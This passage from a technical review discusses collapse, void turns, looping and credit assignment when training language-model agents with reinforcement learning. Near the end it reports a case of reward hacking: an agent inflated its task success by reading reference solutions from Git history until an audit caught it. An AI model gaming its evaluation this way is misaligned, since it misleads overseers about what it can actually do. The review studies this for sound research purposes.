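Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the reasoning from attempt $k$ at task $i$. The test succeeds if the true prompt, $j = i$, gives the highest value, and retrieval accuracy is the share of successes. If the reasoning no longer depends on the task, the true prompt ranks first only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts or 12.5% with the eight in the study's standard batch. The test reuses attempts generated during training and does not need a second model.

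A continuous version compares the log-likelihood of the reasoning under its own prompt with its log-likelihood under an even mixture of all the prompts. The difference, averaged over tokens, is close to zero when the model writes from a template regardless of the prompt.

Passing the test is necessary for good reasoning but not sufficient. A model that copied the Sokoban grid into its reasoning and then ignored it would pass almost every time. The estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 P$ bits for each piece of reasoning, or 3 bits with eight tasks, and it reaches that limit once the text is enough to identify its task with certainty. It is therefore better suited to detecting collapse than to ranking healthy runs.

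### How well the measure predicts success

In runs without countermeasures, mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy within a task remained high. RAGEN-2 then compared runs that differed in the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty or a filter on the training tasks. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

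A correlation of 0.39 is modest. Distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 26 independent runs, and distinguishing −0.14 from zero would take nearly 200. The results therefore favour mutual information as a monitor, but they only weakly support RAGEN-2's further claim that entropy's correlation has the wrong sign.

Individual runs can also depart from the pattern. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the run with the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, solved only 16% of puzzles at its best. The most successful run solved 45%. Its retrieval accuracy was 36%, compared with 54% for the run without a filter.

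Other work supports the narrower point that high entropy does not mean training is going well. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that entropy rose late in training as small Llama and Qwen models trained on household, shopping and search tasks, usually after reward had levelled off. In WebShop, the Llama model's reward dropped abruptly after entropy spiked. The experiments tracked entropy and reward, so they do not show whether the reasoning had become independent of the task.

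*RAGEN-2* also proposes shrinking reasoning as a visible symptom of template collapse, because responses became shorter in all the environments examined. But in Sokoban, responses shortened both with and without the filter that is supposed to prevent template collapse, so template collapse cannot be identified from length alone.

### The proposed cause

The researchers attribute template collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. For a task $x$, let $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ be the variance of the reward across attempts, and let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ be the parameter change that would make trajectory $z$ more likely. The task gradient, which is the part of the update that comes from the reward, is the average of the advantage times $s$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

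$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| = \|\mathbb{E}[A\,s]\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

The last step holds because the baseline is the mean reward, so the average squared advantage equals the reward variance. When the variance is small, the task gradient must also be small, and it is zero for a group with zero variance.

The training objective also includes the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Neither depends on the reward, so their combined gradient does not shrink when the rewards become alike. If the reward variance falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the ceiling on the task gradient falls to a tenth. A regularisation gradient that was once a tenth as large as the task gradient could then match it. RAGEN-2 argues that these terms act in the same way on all reasoning, whatever the task, and gradually erase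 the differences in reasoning between tasks. The entropy bonus still keeps the wording varied.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already linked low reward variance to weak gradients in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). They proved that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when its reward has a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is far from optimal, and they proved the same for PPO. Low reward variance is therefore a problem for policy gradients in general, and replacing the group baseline with a critic does not remove it.

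GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor $\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}$ in the bound. The update therefore need not be small as long as the rewards differ at all, but an appendix to *RAGEN-2* shows that it may be noisy. If chance adds variance $\sigma^2(x)$ to the reward, the error of the GRPO gradient has a lower bound proportional to $\sigma^2(x)/\mathrm{RV}(x)$. In a deterministic game such as Sokoban, a complete trajectory fixes the reward, so $\sigma^2(x)$ and the lower bound are both zero.

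The KL penalty is also an unlikely cause. It pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning may depend strongly on the task, and another appendix proves that a model close enough to its reference has similar mutual information. The argument is more plausible for the entropy bonus, which raises $H(Z \mid X)$ directly. By the identity above, mutual information then falls unless $H(Z)$ rises at least as much.

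### Measuring the gradients

RAGEN-2 tests this account by sorting training tasks by reward variance into six buckets of equal size and measuring the gradients in each. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat, which matches the prediction about their relative sizes.

RAGEN-2 is less clear about the lowest bucket. It states in one place that task gradients there nearly vanish, and in another that substantial gradients persist but carry almost no useful signal. With PPO, such gradients can come from the critic. If all 16 attempts fail but the critic predicted a 20% chance of success, every attempt has an advantage of −0.2 at that point. The resulting update is nonzero but contains no information about which attempt was better.

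In a second experiment on Sokoban, the researchers ranked the eight tasks in each batch by variance and trained four models, each on only one quarter of the ranking.

| Tasks used for training | Reward variance | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
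| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

RAGEN-2 describes the decline as monotonic and as direct causal evidence for its account. But success does not decline between the last two quarters, and their variances are almost the same. In effect, the experiment compares tasks with mixed results to tasks with nearly uniform ones. It shows convincingly that a model learns more from tasks with mixed results, but any account of policy gradients would predict that. It does not show that the KL and entropy terms caused the fall in mutual information.

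Changing those terms is a more direct test, and the results do not favour the proposed mechanism. If the terms were erasing the differences between tasks, strengthening them should have made the problem worse. When the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, entropy changed more than mutual information did, and few runs reached high mutual information. In another comparison, mutual information stayed stable in runs that used entropy or KL regularisation as a countermeasure, but fell sharply in the baseline run.

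Random drift is another possible cause. RAGEN-2 shows that updates with no consistent direction still move the parameters away from their starting point, and that the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of updates. Noise from the critic or from a few lucky attempts could therefore damage the model's reasoning even without regularisation. Training on low-variance tasks with both regularisation terms switched off would help separate the two explanations.

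### Filtering tasks by reward variance

The proposed remedy, signal-to-noise ratio (SNR)-Aware Filtering, removes low-variance tasks from each update. After generating the attempts, the code ranks the tasks by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. Suppose eight tasks have variances of 5, 4, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, totaling 11. The first three account for 10.5, so the filter keeps them and drops the other five. In one Sokoban run, the 90% setting kept an average of 3.2 of the 8 tasks. The number of tasks kept varies by batch, whereas RAGEN's earlier filter kept a fixed share.

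The table below gives each algorithm's highest success rate, in per cent, without and with the filter. MetaMathQA is a set of maths questions, and in Countdown the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
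| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

PPO gained the most from the filter, 6.9 points on average. GRPO's four changes average +2.4 points, although the paper reports an average of +3.7. Dr. GRPO gained less than a point on average, and its poor result on Frozen Lake did not improve. RAGEN's filter also helped GRPO less than PPO, probably because groups with identical rewards already give GRPO no learning signal.

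Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. On 512 validation tasks, GRPO's three-point drop on Frozen Lake is about one standard error. Sokoban results also vary between experiments that appear to use the same settings. Unfiltered runs peaked at 13% to 17%, and runs with the 90% filter at 24% to 38%. Filtering consistently helped in Sokoban, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

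As with RAGEN's filter, part of the benefit may come from training on less data at each step. A control run that kept the half of the tasks with the lowest variance reached 29% in Sokoban without collapsing, whereas the unfiltered run peaked at 17% and collapsed. Keeping the highest-variance half reached 44%, so the choice of tasks also matters. But if low-variance tasks were simply harmful, training mainly on them should not have beaten training on all the tasks.

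### Dividing 128 trajectories between tasks and attempts

The filter needs at least two attempts at each task, because a single reward has no variance. With a fixed budget, more attempts per task mean fewer different tasks. The researchers tested four ways of dividing 128 Sokoban trajectories:

| Tasks × attempts per task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Change in time per update |
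|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | not possible | – |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% | −29% |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% | −41% |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% | −26% |

Without the filter, training on 128 tasks with one attempt each gave a success rate 8 points higher than training on 8 tasks with 16 attempts each. GRPO could not have used one attempt per task, because its baseline would equal the attempt's own reward and every advantage would be zero. A critic can supply a baseline for a single attempt, so training can cover more tasks with the same number of trajectories.

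Comparing only the first and last rows overstates that advantage. Even without filtering, four attempts at each of 32 tasks did as well as one attempt at each of 128 tasks, and the irregular result for 64 × 2 suggests that differences of a few points are unreliable. With the filter, 8 × 16 only matched the unfiltered 128 × 1 run. The filter shortened each update by 26% to 41% because fewer trajectories entered the gradient calculation, but the agent still had to generate all 128.

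### Random environments and discarded attempts

High variance is useful only if it reflects differences between the agent's decisions. If a coin flip decides whether a task succeeds, its reward of 1 or 0 has the highest possible variance, so the filter would rank the task first even though the agent can learn nothing from it. RAGEN-2 tested this in Frozen Lake by increasing the environment's randomness from 0% to 100%. The filter had a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. The Frozen Lake results in the algorithm comparison come from a much easier setting, in which only 2% of moves go in a direction the agent didn't choose.

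Filtering also helps little when all tasks have similar variances. In a separate GRPO run on Frozen Lake, the ratio of the variances' standard deviation to their mean was only 0.33, and the filter lowered success by 5 points. In two Sokoban settings with ratios above 1, it raised success by 3 to 5 points. RAGEN-2 suggests checking this ratio on one batch before using the filter, although three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

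For a reward of 1 or 0, variance is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so the filter in effect selects tasks of medium difficulty. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested that idea on maths problems with more than 50 random seeds per comparison. They predicted the success rate of 24 candidate problems before generating any answers, then trained mostly on those closest to 50%. With the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one small Qwen model and 0.8 on another. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so a filter needs to be compared with a well-tuned baseline. Filtering may help agents more, because their training can collapse without it.

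Selecting tasks before generating attempts also avoids the main waste in variance filtering, which grows with trajectory length. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes several points at which training code can intervene. DAPO acts only after the attempts have finished, while GRESO uses past rewards to predict uniform groups before generation. The paper's own method uses disagreement among unfinished attempts to decide whether to stop a whole group early. Pilot-Commit, listed in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), runs some trial attempts first and uses their variance to allocate the rest.

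These methods save compute by skipping tasks at which the agent always fails, so they do not help it learn those tasks. Razin and colleagues looked for ways to make such inputs informative. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus were not enough, but a short phase of supervised training on example answers reduced the number of inputs with near-zero variance. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. Those experiments used single responses. For a long agent task, the equivalent would be demonstrations of complete successful trajectories.

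## Tool-using agents that loop or produce empty turns

RAGEN and RAGEN-2 found collapse mainly in games of a few turns, where it showed most clearly in the text of the model's reasoning. In agents that run code, search documents or edit software, collapse can also show in their actions. Some stop making valid tool calls, while others take twice as many turns for little gain. The group baseline could contribute to both problems, because it gives every turn in a trajectory the same credit. But faults in the training software, a badly designed reward or lost context can produce similar behaviour.

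### Void turns in maths agents

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve maths problems by writing Python code, reading its output and continuing. Training used GRPO without prior supervised fine-tuning, and allowed five turns at first and ten later. It was stable when the model had a single turn, but with several turns the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

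Many of the failing trajectories contained what Xue and colleagues call a void turn, one with neither a final answer nor a complete code block (or, for tools in general, a complete tool call). The model may stop partway through a program, repeat itself or end its response too early. No code runs, so the turn adds no new information and does not finish the task.

Xue and colleagues trace these turns to the tool output. Training code masks that output so the model does not learn to imitate it, but the model still reads it before writing its next response. An error trace can look very different from the model's pretraining data. The next response then contains more improbable tokens, which become part of the context for the following turn. In one four-turn example, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, improbable stretches appeared in the second and third, and the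 fourth was nonsense.

Improbable tokens also produce large gradients. Measured at the model's output scores, before they become probabilities, the gradient for a sampled token $c$ has a size proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P(j)$ is the probability of each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. If it samples the likely token, the square root is about 0.014. If it samples the unlikely one, the square root is 1.4, a hundred times as large.

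Clipping does not limit this when the advantage is negative and a token has become more likely since sampling, because PPO's objective then uses the unclipped term. A token can become more likely as a side effect of updates to other tokens. The ratio $\rho$ can grow very large if the token was improbable when sampled. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 20, whereas a token that started at 0.5 can at most double. Failed trajectories with many improbable tokens can therefore dominate an update.

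SimpleTIR addresses the problem by leaving every trajectory with a void turn out of the update. The table compares this with other ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages on two sets of competition maths problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
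| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop trajectories with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The scores for the unstable methods are their best within 1,000 gradient steps, so the gap does not come from testing them after they had collapsed. Ordinary multi-turn training scored slightly lower on AIME than a model trained without tools, which scored 22.1%.

Stopping at a void turn keeps the model from writing more nonsense, but the attempt still fails and GRPO penalises all of its turns. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor result to the penalty on valid early turns, which discourages those turns and pushes the model towards answering in a single turn. That is plausible, but dropping the trajectory removes both this penalty and the large gradients from improbable tokens. A run that masked only the void turn and kept the penalty on the turns before it would help separate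 the two effects.

The filter also relies on void turns being rare in successful attempts and easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for maths with a code interpreter, but Xue and colleagues caution that the filter may not work for other tasks. A customer-service agent, for example, may have good reason to end a turn by asking the customer a question.

### Why search agents collapse under GRPO

Search-R1, a 2025 project that trains language models to answer questions with a search engine, found that GRPO learned quickly but was prone to sudden collapse, while PPO was more stable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed the same set-up with base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had at most three turns. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

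Deng and colleagues attribute this to lazy likelihood displacement. An update is supposed to make correct responses more likely, but their likelihood barely rises or even falls. For an action $y_t$ in a correct response, they measure the change as

$$\Delta_t = \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{context})$$

and count it as displacement when $\Delta_t$ does not exceed a threshold $\epsilon$ that is small, zero or negative. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses stayed almost constant at first, although the reward was rising. From about step 60 to step 120 it declined slowly while the reward kept improving. It then fell sharply as the gradients exploded, and the reward collapsed.

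The proposed mechanism is interference between responses. All responses share the model's parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a wrong response can also lower the probability of a correct one. The effect is strongest when the model represents the two similarly and gave the wrong response a low probability, because improbable tokens produce large gradients. Deng and colleagues describe a "death spiral" in which each drop in likelihood leaves the model with less probable responses, whose gradients interfere even more in the next update.

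Search agents are vulnerable because correct and wrong responses often begin the same way. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of the wrong responses retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct response. GRPO penalised those good searches for mistakes the model made later.

Shared credit alone does not explain the fall. A useful first turn normally occurs more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so its average advantage is positive. But once nearly every attempt starts with a good search, the positive and negative advantages on that search almost cancel. Interference between differently worded responses can then determine whether the search becomes more or less likely.

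The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment by Deng and colleagues. They generated eight attempts per question and kept the questions with mixed results. For each question, they applied one GRPO update from the same starting parameters and measured the likelihood of the correct responses before and after. At checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions. They also report a rise in entropy, but this is weaker evidence because entropy is the average negative log-probability of the model's own samples, so it measures much the same thing.

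In this collapse, the likelihood fell while response length and the frequency of valid searches stayed almost flat. The agent was not looping, so a monitor that counted turns would have given no warning.

The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when an action in a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely overall. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. Suppose an update to a two-token action lowers the first token's log-probability by 0.3 and raises the second's by 0.1. The action has become less likely, so the penalty is 0.3 before averaging and weighting. If the second token's log-probability had risen by 0.4, there would be no penalty.

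In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO collapsed at about step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy (%) across seven question-answering benchmarks. The PPO and GRPO figures are Search-R1's published results, and those for GRPO come from the best checkpoint before collapse.

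| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

PPO's greater stability produced a clearly better model in only one of the four cases, and GRPO with the penalty beat PPO in all four. Preventing this collapse therefore did not require a critic. A critic might still help, but a fair test would require training PPO with the same penalty.

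Even when LLDS stabilized training, the 3-billion-parameter base model tended to search only once. When Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty on final-answer tokens to encourage more searching, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.0%.

### A software agent that took twice as many turns

An agent's runs can also get longer without the agent breaking down. In *EvoTrainer*, a language model proposes changes to the training of other models and inspects the results. One case is a 4-billion-parameter agent that repairs software repositories. Its validation score is the share of attempts that pass hidden tests, with eight attempts at each of 77 tasks.

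| | Step 0 | Step 75 | Step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | – | 29.71% | 33.28% |
| Average turns | 35.7 | 36–37 | 76.3 |
| Attempts longer than 70 turns | 7.8% | – | 60.7% |
| Degenerate trajectories | 23 | – | 194 |
| Shaped training reward | 0.59 | – | 0.45 |

The score rose by 22 successes in 616 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that increase would be less than one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The turn count rose far more. If the averages describe the same attempts, the agent took about 1,100 extra turns for each additional success.

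*EvoTrainer* sorts degenerate trajectories into three categories:

- Abandonment: at most three turns and no edit.
- Idle failure: no edit and no reward for correctness.
- Echo Trap: more than 60 turns and no reward for correctness.

The last category is named "Echo Trap" after RAGEN's term for repetitive reasoning, but its rule does not check for repetition. An agent that fails after spending 61 turns testing different explanations for a difficult bug would still count. Once the average attempt lasts 76 turns, most failures qualify automatically. The increase from 23 to 194 therefore partly reflects longer attempts, and it does not show how many agents were repeating themselves.

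The system rejected this version to avoid the long trajectories and kept another that scored 31.49% on validation, nearly two points lower. That choice is defensible given the size of the test and the fall in training reward.

Uniform credit may have encouraged the extra turns, since GRPO reinforces every detour in a successful attempt. But *EvoTrainer*'s published objective also divides each trajectory's loss by its length. If turns are similar in size, each token in a failed 76-turn attempt gets about half the penalty of a token in a failed 36-turn attempt. Dr. GRPO removes this length bias, which could make failed attempts longer even if every turn contributed equally to the outcome. A run without the division would show how much it contributed to the growth in turns.

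Penalising length directly made matters worse. In later versions, the training code multiplied the correctness reward by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{number of turns}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

In one of them, the average attempt shrank from 36.5 turns to one by step 175, and success fell from 24.7% to zero. Because this version gave partial credit, the agent still received a correctness score of 0.91 and could collect nearly the full reward by stopping immediately. By then, 97.4% of the groups had almost no variation in reward, which left little signal to reverse the collapse. A version with partial credit but no multiplier remained usable for hundreds of steps. The collapse happened because the reward favoured stopping, and better credit assignment would only have taught the agent to stop sooner.

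### More turns after summarising the history

Long tasks eventually fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. SUPO, a 2025 method, lets an agent continue by replacing its earlier history with a rolling summary. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared SUPO with ordinary GRPO and the paper's own method on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require long searches. Each model call could use 32,000 tokens of context, and the two methods that compress history could rebuild that context up to five times.

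Xie and colleagues have the agent keep a short note on each turn instead of a single summary. When the context fills up, the agent chooses up to eight earlier notes to keep, and the latest three turns stay automatically. ECHO then uses those choices to assign credit. In a successful attempt, it rewards the final stretch of work, the earlier turns whose notes the agent selected, those notes, and the choice to keep them. Other turns receive no positive credit. ECHO still compares each attempt with its group, but it discards negative advantages.

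| | GRPO | SUPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 32B model | 28.9% | 36.1% | 43.4% |
| Final average turns, 32B model | – | 62.5 | 45.3 |
| Accuracy, 30B mixture-of-experts model | 22.9% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

The number of turns grew in both a successful run and a failed one, so the turn count alone could not have distinguished them. The 32-billion-parameter model took more turns with SUPO than with GRPO and was more accurate. In the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, accuracy improved at first, then fell to 13.3% by step 50 while the number of turns kept rising.

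An ablation links some of the growth to credit assignment. When Xie and colleagues kept ECHO's notes but gave every token the usual trajectory-level advantage, accuracy fell and attempts became longer. On a separate set of benchmarks not used in training, average accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.6%, close to SUPO's 34.8%.

This ablation is better evidence than a comparison between ECHO and SUPO, which differ in both memory and credit assignment. However, it appears to restore negative advantages as well as credit for unselected turns, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing which turns to reward. ECHO also only approximates which turns were useful, since a turn can help without its note appearing in the final context, for example by ruling out a false lead early on. Still, the result suggests that a group baseline can work better on long tasks when training does not spread its advantage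 over the whole trajectory.

### Mismatched software and lost memory

As in RAGEN, small differences between the program that generates attempts and the one that computes updates could also cause collapse. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of this mismatch in a 122-billion-parameter agent that can operate a Linux terminal for 300 turns or more.

One source of error is the conversion of text back into tokens. The software that connects the model to the terminal stores each message as text and converts the whole history back into tokens before the next turn. Several token sequences can produce the same text, so this conversion may not recover the sequence the model wrote. When it doesn't, the trainer computes probabilities for tokens the model never sampled, or for the right tokens in the wrong context. Each turn can introduce such an error, and an error in an early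 turn changes the context for all later turns.

The other source is specific to mixture-of-experts models. At each layer, T1's model chooses 8 of 256 subnetworks, called experts, for every token. A tiny numerical difference between the two programs can change that choice, so the update may adjust experts that did not produce the action. Yang and colleagues address the first source by training on the exact tokens that the model sampled. They address the second by recording the model's choice of experts and replaying it during the update. Together, these changes reduced the gap in log-probability between the two programs from 0.021 to 0.013.

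A gap of 0.021 is a difference of only about 2% in the probability of one token, but a long trajectory can contain around 10,000 trained tokens. Mismatch is therefore a serious alternative explanation for instability in long tasks, particularly in mixture-of-experts models such as the one that failed under SUPO. Mismatch alone cannot easily explain that failure, since ECHO remained stable with the same model. SimpleTIR and the Search-R1 experiments used dense models, so any mismatch there could only have come from differences in tokens or numerical calculation.

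Deng and colleagues reject mismatch as the cause of the Search-R1 collapse because it does not explain why PPO was stable in comparable settings. That argument is weak, because the two algorithms could amplify the same error to different degrees, and PPO did collapse in RAGEN's games. The single-update experiment is more convincing because correct responses became less likely before errors could build up. But its checkpoints came from a run that mismatch may already have affected. Repeating that run with matched software would show whether likelihood displacement occurs without mismatch.

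Lost memory is another possible cause of extra turns. An agent without a usable summary may have to reopen files and rerun tests, even if training credited its earlier actions well. This could explain part of SUPO's growth in turns if its rolling summary leaves out details the agent needs later.

To test whether an agent loops because it has lost its history, one can restore that history and rerun the same checkpoint. If the checkpoint needs far fewer turns with the full transcript or a working summary, lost memory caused at least some of the extra turns. If it still repeats itself, the problem is probably in the model, but the test doesn't show whether credit assignment, the reward or mismatched software caused it.

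### Telling useful turns from loops

Extra turns are useful if they bring in new information or make a helpful change to the state of the task. For a search agent, that means retrieving documents it has not seen. For a software agent, it could mean reading a new part of the code, making a relevant edit or running a test whose result narrows down the fault. Running the same test again after an edit also gives new evidence, but rerunning it on unchanged code usually does not.

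Several training records give partial evidence that an agent is looping or producing empty turns. *EvoTrainer* tracks whether its software agent searches before editing and tests after editing, which is more informative than length. A count of void turns identifies attempts in which the agent has stopped using its tools, and the likelihood of correct responses can reveal deterioration even when the number of searches stays normal. None of these measures is enough by itself. For example, an agent could repeatedly edit and test the same line and still pass a check for editing followed by testing.

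Success rates also need an audit. In another *EvoTrainer* case, a 9-billion-parameter agent appeared to solve 48.80% of its tasks, but it had found the reference solutions in the repositories' Git history. When the researchers removed access to those solutions, it scored 31.04%. The audit had flagged unusual Git commands and a late jump in response length. A monitor that checked only for repetition would have classed those commands as useful work, because they supplied new information.

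The easiest way to measure the value of later turns is to limit them. In SimpleTIR, raising the maximum number of turns improved results on MATH500 but brought no clear benefit on AIME 2024. For *EvoTrainer*'s 4-billion-parameter agent, one could rerun the step-125 checkpoint with a limit of 40 turns. If it still solved about a third of the tasks, most of the added turns were wasted. If success fell sharply, the agent had come to depend on them, and the next step would be to find out whether a better-trained agent could do the same work in fewer turns.

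## GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

One way to find out whether a turn was useful is to go back to the state before it, try other actions there and compare the outcomes. This quickly becomes impractical. With eight attempts of 50 turns each, trying four other actions at every turn would add 1,600 partial attempts for a single task. In May 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which needs no extra attempts. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results, and GiGPO compares the actions the agent took there. This gives each turn its own credit without a critic, but only where states recur.

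### Two advantages for each action

The training code first samples $N$ attempts at one task from the same starting state. It gives each attempt $\tau_i$ a trajectory-level advantage $A^E(\tau_i)$, which is its GRPO advantage or, in a second version of the method, its Dr. GRPO advantage.

Next, the code stores the states from all $N$ attempts in a hash table, so it can find identical states without comparing every pair. Two visits to the same state share an entry even if they come from different attempts or different turns. Feng and colleagues call such a state an anchor state, $\tilde s$, and the actions taken from it form a step-level group, $G^S(\tilde s)$.

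To compare those actions, the code needs an outcome for each. It uses the discounted return, which adds up the rewards from that turn onwards and counts later ones for less:

$$R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k^{(i)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a single reward of 1 at the end, an action taken $n$ turns before success has a return of $0.95^n$. In a failed attempt, every return is 0. The step-level advantage compares each return with the average for that anchor state, and the final advantage adds the two levels together:

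$$A^S(a_t^{(i)}) = \frac{R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}\left(G^S(\tilde s)\right)}{F}, \qquad A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\, A^S(a_t^{(i)})$$

The mean is over the returns in the step-level group. The divisor $F$ is their standard deviation in the GRPO version and 1 in the Dr. GRPO version. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it. The sum replaces GRPO's advantage for every token the model wrote in that turn, and the clipping and KL penalty stay the same.

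The average return from an anchor state estimates the state's value, which is also what a critic predicts. GiGPO's step-level advantage therefore resembles PPO's advantage at $\lambda = 1$, except that the baseline comes from a handful of visits instead of a trained network. In the three-turn repair task, one failed attempt opened the right file and diagnosed the bug correctly. Suppose the successful attempt also opened that file and the other two did not. With $F = 1$ and no discount, the failed attempt's first turn receives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and its second receives 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, the same advantages they received with the critic at $\lambda = 1$.

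GiGPO thus shares the main limitation of a critic that does not bootstrap. Leaving aside small penalties for invalid actions, it cannot give a positive step-level advantage to a good turn in a failed attempt, because no return in the group is below zero. It also learns nothing from a task that every attempt fails. A task that every attempt solves can still be informative, since the discount favours actions that led to success sooner. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate these differences, as it can with GRPO in Sokoban.

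### A shopping agent that clicks the wrong item

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and completes the task. In another, it clicks "next page" on the same results page and never finds the product. The results page therefore appears three times, with a different action each time.

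Suppose the reward of 1 arrives three turns after the first click and one turn after the second. The average return is 0.602, and with $F = 1$ the step-level advantages are:

| Action on the results page | Return | Step-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, in the successful attempt | 0.95³ = 0.857 | +0.25 |
| Right item, in the successful attempt | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Next page, in the failed attempt | 0 | −0.60 |

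GRPO would give the two clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. GiGPO ranks all three actions correctly, but it still reinforces the wrong click. With only these two attempts, the trajectory-level advantage adds another +0.50 to both clicks, which brings them to +0.75 and +0.85.

The wrong click scores above average only because the group includes a failed attempt. If the group contained only the successful attempt, the returns of 0.857 and 0.95 would give the wrong click an advantage of −0.05 and the right one +0.05. With the failure included, the group would need ten visits that ended in the right click before the wrong click fell below average. GiGPO therefore penalises detours mainly on tasks that the agent already solves most of the time.

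The difference between the two clicks also comes entirely from the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, both would have a return of 1 and the same advantage. Within a single successful attempt, GiGPO measures only how long success took after each action, so it cannot distinguish a two-turn mistake from two turns of necessary preparation.

Repeated visits also create a statistical problem. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it does not depend on the action being judged. Here, the wrong click on the agent's first visit to the page led to the second visit, so the click influenced its own baseline. The equivalence between Dr. GRPO and RLOO does not cover repeated visits within an attempt.

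### Results in ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for 150 updates. Each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. An attempt could last up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. PPO used the same total of 128 attempts per update. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
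|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 ± 3.1 | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 51.5 ± 2.9 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 75.5 ± 4.6 | 52.1 ± 6.7 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
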